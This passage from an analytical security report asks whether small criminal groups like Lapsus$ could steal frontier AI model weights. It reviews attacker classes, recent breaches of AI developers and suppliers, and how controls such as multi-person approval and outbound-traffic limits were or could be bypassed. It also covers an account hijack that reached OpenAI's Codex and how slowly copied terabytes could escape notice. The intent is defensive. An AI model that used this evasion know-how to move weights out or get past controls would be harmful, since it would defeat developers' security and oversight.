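RAND scores bribery 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, and only extortion rises as sharply between neighbouring classes. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ sometimes got in through employees it had recruited. Either the group was working at OC3 level in those cases, or RAND underrated what attackers with small budgets can do with a bribe.

RAND may well have underrated bribery. Some phone shop workers performed SIM swaps for $500 to $1,000, which even an OC1 attacker could afford, although an engineer at an AI company would presumably be harder to bribe. RAND's experts also gave widely varying answers about human intelligence, the category that includes bribery.

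No source links a paid insider to the Nvidia breach, so RAND's scores for social engineering are the most relevant to it. RAND considers a social engineering attack on an average company likely to succeed for OC2 attackers and very likely to succeed for OC3. The Nvidia breach is evidence that such an attack could also succeed against a much richer company with more to lose.

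## What would be different in a theft of model weights

A thief who wanted model weights would have to get into the developer's network, reach the systems that hold the weights, copy the files out, and then run, sell or publish them. The Nvidia breach is good evidence that small groups can get into a developer's network, but weaker evidence about the later steps, because companies keep source code where many engineers can open it and have good reasons to keep weights where fewer people can.

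### Getting into an AI developer or its suppliers

AI developers in 2026 know they are targets and have had four years to learn from breaches like Nvidia's. Even so, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into OpenAI's main private code repository in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reported that it took them less than 72 hours.

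The researchers started at OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on outside software called Discourse. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), a specially made image file let them run commands on the forum's server. A separate fault in OpenAI's login system then let them move from forum sessions to employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's code. The researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change to the repository, which proved they had access, and then stopped.

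Deutscher (2026) explained in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that the image flaw had been patched about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the patch. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write the attack. Their first version, written with Claude Opus 4.8, failed against OpenAI's server, but they got past the server's defences soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.

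These were skilled professionals hoping for a reward, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. No extortion gang is known to have done what they did. But three people with ordinary AI subscriptions and a few days to spare are close to RAND's OC2 category, which describes a capable individual with up to $10,000. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to accept the general point. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes old security gaps, including forgotten permissions, easier to find and exploit.

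Attackers can also get in through a company's suppliers. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, and through it added malicious code to LiteLLM. The altered versions were available for only 40 minutes, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reported an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that they had reached 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia and Samsung. CloudSEK reconstructed who might have been exposed, so these are not confirmed break-ins.

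One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether the breach had exposed its own training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data. It published samples that seemed to come from Mercor's internal messages and ticketing system, but teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that Mercor had not confirmed any connection to the group's claims.

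There is little reason to assume that the group using the Lapsus$ name in the Mercor case was the one that breached Nvidia. Arion Kurtaj was in detention at the time, and the FBI had seen no activity by the original group since September 2022. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reported in July that Lapsus$ had announced its dissolution in a mocking letter to the agencies hunting it. It treats Lapsus$ as a single gang with a five-year history, but anyone can use a famous name. The Mercor case does show that an attacker can get at AI developers' secrets through a contractor, much as Lapsus$ used Sitel to get into Okta.

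### From a foothold to the weights

Lapsus$ seems to have got deep into Nvidia's network. Copying the password hashes of a whole company directory normally requires administrator rights over that directory, which give access to most of the systems that depend on it. If an AI developer protected its weights only with the company login system, an intruder with those rights could probably reach them.

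RAND argues that weights are easier to secure than other AI secrets. Many employees need to use a model but few need to read its weights, so a developer can give staff an interface that runs the model and makes the weights hard to copy. RAND includes such interfaces in SL3, the level of protection meant to stop crime syndicates. But the developer cannot disconnect the weights from the internet, because paying customers expect the model to be available all the time.

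RAND's measures for SL2 and SL3 also include hardware security keys, keeping weights only on servers, and requiring several people to approve sensitive access. Together, these measures would hinder most of what Lapsus$ did. Hardware keys defeat SIM swaps and fake login pages. If the weights are only on servers, an intruder who takes over a support engineer's laptop, as in the Okta breach, still has no copy of them. A restricted interface prevents the intruder from downloading everything the hijacked account can use. If copying the weights requires a colleague's approval, deceiving one employee is not enough to steal them.

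Stolen tokens can get around several of these protections at once, as a second attack on LiteLLM showed in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally published in a file in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into an internal tool and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service that stores its code. GitHub issues these tokens after a user passes the login checks, so the attacker did not have to pass them. The attacker then collected two engineers' tokens.

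LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule the same week, so that any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release and another to approve it. According to Wang, the owner's token would have let the attacker turn off the device rule anyway. Approval by several people therefore protects weights only if each must use a device that an intruder cannot control remotely, and no single administrator can cancel the requirement.

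LiteLLM does not protect frontier weights, and the leading developers presumably have stricter controls. Neither of the two best-known intrusions at OpenAI reached the weights. In early 2023 someone got into an internal forum where employees discussed new technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*. Digital Trends reported that the company believed the intruder was a single person with no ties to a foreign power.

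The repository that the Hacktron team reached in 2026 contains no weights either, according to people familiar with OpenAI's systems cited in 凤凰网's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the researchers chose to stop, so nobody knows how much further they could have gone. The step from code to weights is the weakest in the argument from Nvidia to model weights. Intruders have repeatedly reached the code and conversations of technology companies, but there is no public case in which they went on to reach a frontier model's weights.

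### Copying terabytes without being noticed

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, though this figure is unconfirmed. RAND puts the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, about twice what the group claimed.

RAND thinks the size of the weights makes their theft easier to notice or prevent, but that depends on how quickly the thief has to work. If the intruders were in Nvidia's network from 15 to 23 February, they could have copied a terabyte at a steady 12 megabits a second, about what two or three people use to watch high-definition video. That could easily go unnoticed in the traffic of a company with 22,000 employees.

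The large size of the weights protects them much more if the developer limits how much data can leave the machines that hold them. If those machines could send out only one megabit a second, copying a terabyte would take about three months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outbound traffic for this reason, and that two people had to authorise access to its weights. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block connections from its systems to the internet unless someone had specifically approved them.

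The servers that answer customers are harder to restrict, because they have to send data out. A service that sends a billion replies a day, at a kilobyte each, already sends out a terabyte. Spread over a thousand servers, that is only a gigabyte each, so anyone monitoring the traffic of each server would notice if one suddenly sent out hundreds of times as much. A thief could also shrink the weights before copying them. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

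An incomplete copy of a model is also worth much less than an incomplete copy of source code. Part of Nvidia's source code is still readable and may contain something valuable, but a model will not normally run with only a tenth of its weights. Lapsus$ often took whatever data was easiest to reach and boasted about it early. A group with those habits could still embarrass an AI developer, but it would probably struggle to steal a whole model.

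### Running a stolen model or publishing it

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power cost less than a cent per thousand words, but the thief needs a lot of hardware at once. A two-terabyte model fills the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a teenager could not run it on a gaming computer. A crime syndicate could rent the chips without much trouble.

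Criminals also steal computing power. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 collected passwords and keys from the computers of people who installed it. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the release had about 49,000 downloads, and that within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. Someone who only wants free use of a strong model can therefore get it without stealing any weights. But the developer can still monitor a stolen account and shut it off, which it can't do with stolen weights.

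Publishing weights takes no special hardware. Lapsus$ posted download links to Nvidia's files on Telegram, and it could have done the same with a model it had no means of running. Anyone with enough chips could then have run the model and removed its safeguards. Nvidia's stolen certificates stayed in use for years even though Windows had a list for revoking them, and no such list exists for model weights. The group's limited resources would have done very little to reduce the harm from publication, and its taste for publicity would have made that harm worse.

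### Whether source code is the better comparison

The Nvidia breach looks more like a theft of an AI developer's research secrets than a theft of its weights. A separate RAND study of those secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some are small enough to leak in a conversation or through a glance at a screen.

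The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, compared with 38 for weights in the 2024 report. The study's participants thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, even amateurs. For weights, RAND gave bribery the lowest possible score for attackers with small budgets. The two judgments are compatible, since an employee can pass on an idea in conversation but not the trillion numbers that may make up a model's weights.

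Recent incidents fit this picture. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI read staff discussions, and Deutscher reports that the repository Hacktron reached held the company's "algorithmic secrets". The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the Mercor breach may have exposed how leading developers train their models. In September 2026 someone offered code from the French developer Mistral for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) noted that the code looked a lot like material leaked in May.

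Insights may also keep their value for longer than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a stolen model after two years with an eighth of the computing power originally needed. A rival that had stolen the insights could keep building on them. But only an organisation that can afford to train large models can use insights directly, whereas stolen weights are useful to anyone who can run them. A group like Lapsus$ would mainly sell or leak the insights.

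The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and an intruder can learn from source code where the weights are and how the systems around them work. The study also says a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2. If developers do this, a successful theft of code will be weak evidence of how well they protect their weights.

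### Which attackers developers plan for

Anthropic's published plans include defending against a group like Lapsus$. The security standard it began applying to its strongest models in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process weights, and state programmes that specifically target the company.

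Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The Nvidia operation was probably near the top of OC2 or the bottom of OC3, so SL2 protection might not stop a repeat of it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists security controls such as restricted access and independent audits, but is less clear about which attackers they should stop.

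The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers some choice over which attackers to defend against. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. All of these commitments are statements of intent. The Hacktron team got into OpenAI more than a year after OpenAI published its framework, although the team reached code, and the framework's strictest protections are for models.

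### Leaks and thefts so far

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly known to have broken into an AI developer and stolen the weights of a frontier model that the developer kept to itself. RAND's 2024 report notes that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and neither leak was a break-in.

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. These leaks are good evidence that weights spread quickly and cannot be recalled, but they don't show that anyone can get weights out of a guarded network, because both companies had already given theirs to outsiders.

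The most serious public accusations of copying concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The copier sends the original model large numbers of questions, without accessing its weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

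A theft of weights could have happened without becoming public. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, or may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the 2023 intruder. A spy service would also have strong reason to stay silent. A gang like Lapsus$ would almost certainly have announced the theft, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that no publicity-seeking group has stolen weights yet.
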